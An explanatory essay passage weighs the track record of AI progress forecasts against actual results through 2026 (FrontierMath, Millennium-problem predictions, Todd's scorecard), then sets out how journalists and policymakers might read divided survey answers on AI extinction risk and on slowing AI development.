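Researchers have a mixed record even in predicting what AI will be able to do, where their expertise should help most. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI survey and concluded that, overall, researchers had been "just right" about the speed of progress. But the blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

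These findings are compatible because the 2016 milestones covered many kinds of task. AI had learned to write high school essays but still could not fold laundry or beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds. An average over all the milestones can look accurate even if forecasters predicted language milestones too late and robotics milestones too early.

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were fairly accurate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the median answers in a forecasting survey with the actual results at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected AI to score 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their median forecast was 20 points too low.

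Forecasters did worse after that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things that company leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

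The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, ESPAI asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. The forecast in ESPAI's previous round was about 2050, so researchers had moved their forecast slightly later.

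Todd's forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts on the LEAP panel. AI passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

Todd's scorecard warrants caution. He argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so rapid progress supports his own position. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. Several of them concern related abilities in mathematics and programming, so one unexpected improvement could have made many forecasts wrong at once.

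A group's past forecasts may not be a good guide to its next one. By spring 2026 the superforecasters, who had earlier predicted some of the slowest progress, expected faster progress than the experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

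The forecasting record is a good reason to suspect that researchers' dates for HLMI are too late, particularly the late dates from outside Asia, but it does not show whether their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too low. According to Todd, most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected it to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Because human extinction would leave no one to compare forecasts with the outcome, nobody can score extinction forecasts in the same way.

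The record also complicates the UCL team's advice to be sceptical of people with financial stakes. Company leaders had reason to exaggerate, and did, but in this period they were closer to the truth than disinterested forecasters were. So a financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims, but not to assume they are false.

### Reporting a divided field

According to Scientific American, headlines in early 2024 reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That wording makes the median answer sound like a shared conclusion, and it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which the question included. It would be more accurate to say that in a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a survey the following year, only 3% of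 respondents named existential risk as their main worry.

Journalists should also say who answered, when and to what question, and give the spread of the answers as well as the middle. If they report a difference between regions, they should give the share of respondents in each region whose answers were above a threshold, because medians exaggerate small gaps. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend seeking views beyond those of the few powerful people who dominate the debate. This is good advice, but a reporter who quotes an enthusiast and a pessimist should also say roughly how common each view is.

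The kind of expert agreement policymakers need depends on the decision. Funding more research on AI safety requires only that the risk is not negligible, and researchers agree on this more than on most questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents wanted society to give such research higher priority. A costly restriction on AI development is harder to justify without some idea of how large the risk is and how much the restriction would reduce it, and the surveys can't establish either.

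The share of respondents who name a risk as their main worry also doesn't show how much attention governments should give it. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. The 3% figure doesn't support that position, though there may be good arguments for it. Few people would name a nuclear accident as their main worry about electricity, but governments still regulate reactors strictly.

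In 2023, about 35% of ESPAI's respondents thought that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted faster progress. In the November 2026 survey that Sandle describes, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. ESPAI's question was about AI progress in general and the newer survey's was about the most capable systems, so part or all of the difference could come from the questions rather than from growing support for a slowdown.
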